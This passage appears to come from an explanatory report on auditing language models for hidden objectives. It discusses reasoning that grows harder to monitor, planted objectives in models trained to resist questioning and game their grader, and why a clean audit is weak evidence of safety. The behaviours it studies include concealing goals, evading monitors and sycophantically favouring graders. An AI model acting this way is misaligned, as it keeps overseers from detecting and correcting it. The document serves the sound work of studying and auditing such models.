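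One reason for the change is that written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors that read activations could make up for some of this loss, but AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood.

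### Do planted objectives resemble natural ones?

Planted objectives are in some ways unrealistically easy to find. In Anthropic's experiment, the training data included hundreds of documents that explained the model's behaviour, placed next to one another. A model that came to favour agreement through millions of ratings might have no such documents in its data. *AuditBench* also notes that narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, whereas a natural objective may be more diffuse.

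Planted objectives may be harder to find than natural ones in one respect. The researchers trained their models to resist questioning, while a model that became sycophantic by accident might describe its behaviour quite openly. It is therefore unclear whether success rates on planted objectives overestimate or underestimate success rates on natural ones.

A model may also have no single objective to find, since it can follow its grader on some tasks and rely on habits for others. Anthropic's teams could check their theory against a list of 52 biases with one common cause. Auditors of an ordinary model have no such list, so they need to make predictions that could turn out to be wrong, as in the experiments that gave copies of a model opposite beliefs about its grader.

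An audit that finds nothing may be weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose auditors think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that they would find one, if it existed, 22% of the time, the average for the hardest models in *AuditBench*. Even if they never raise a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 8%. If they succeeded 58% of the time, as the best tool does, the chance would fall to about 4.5%. Real auditors will sometimes raise false alarms, and the benchmark doesn't measure how often, because every model in it has a planted behaviour.
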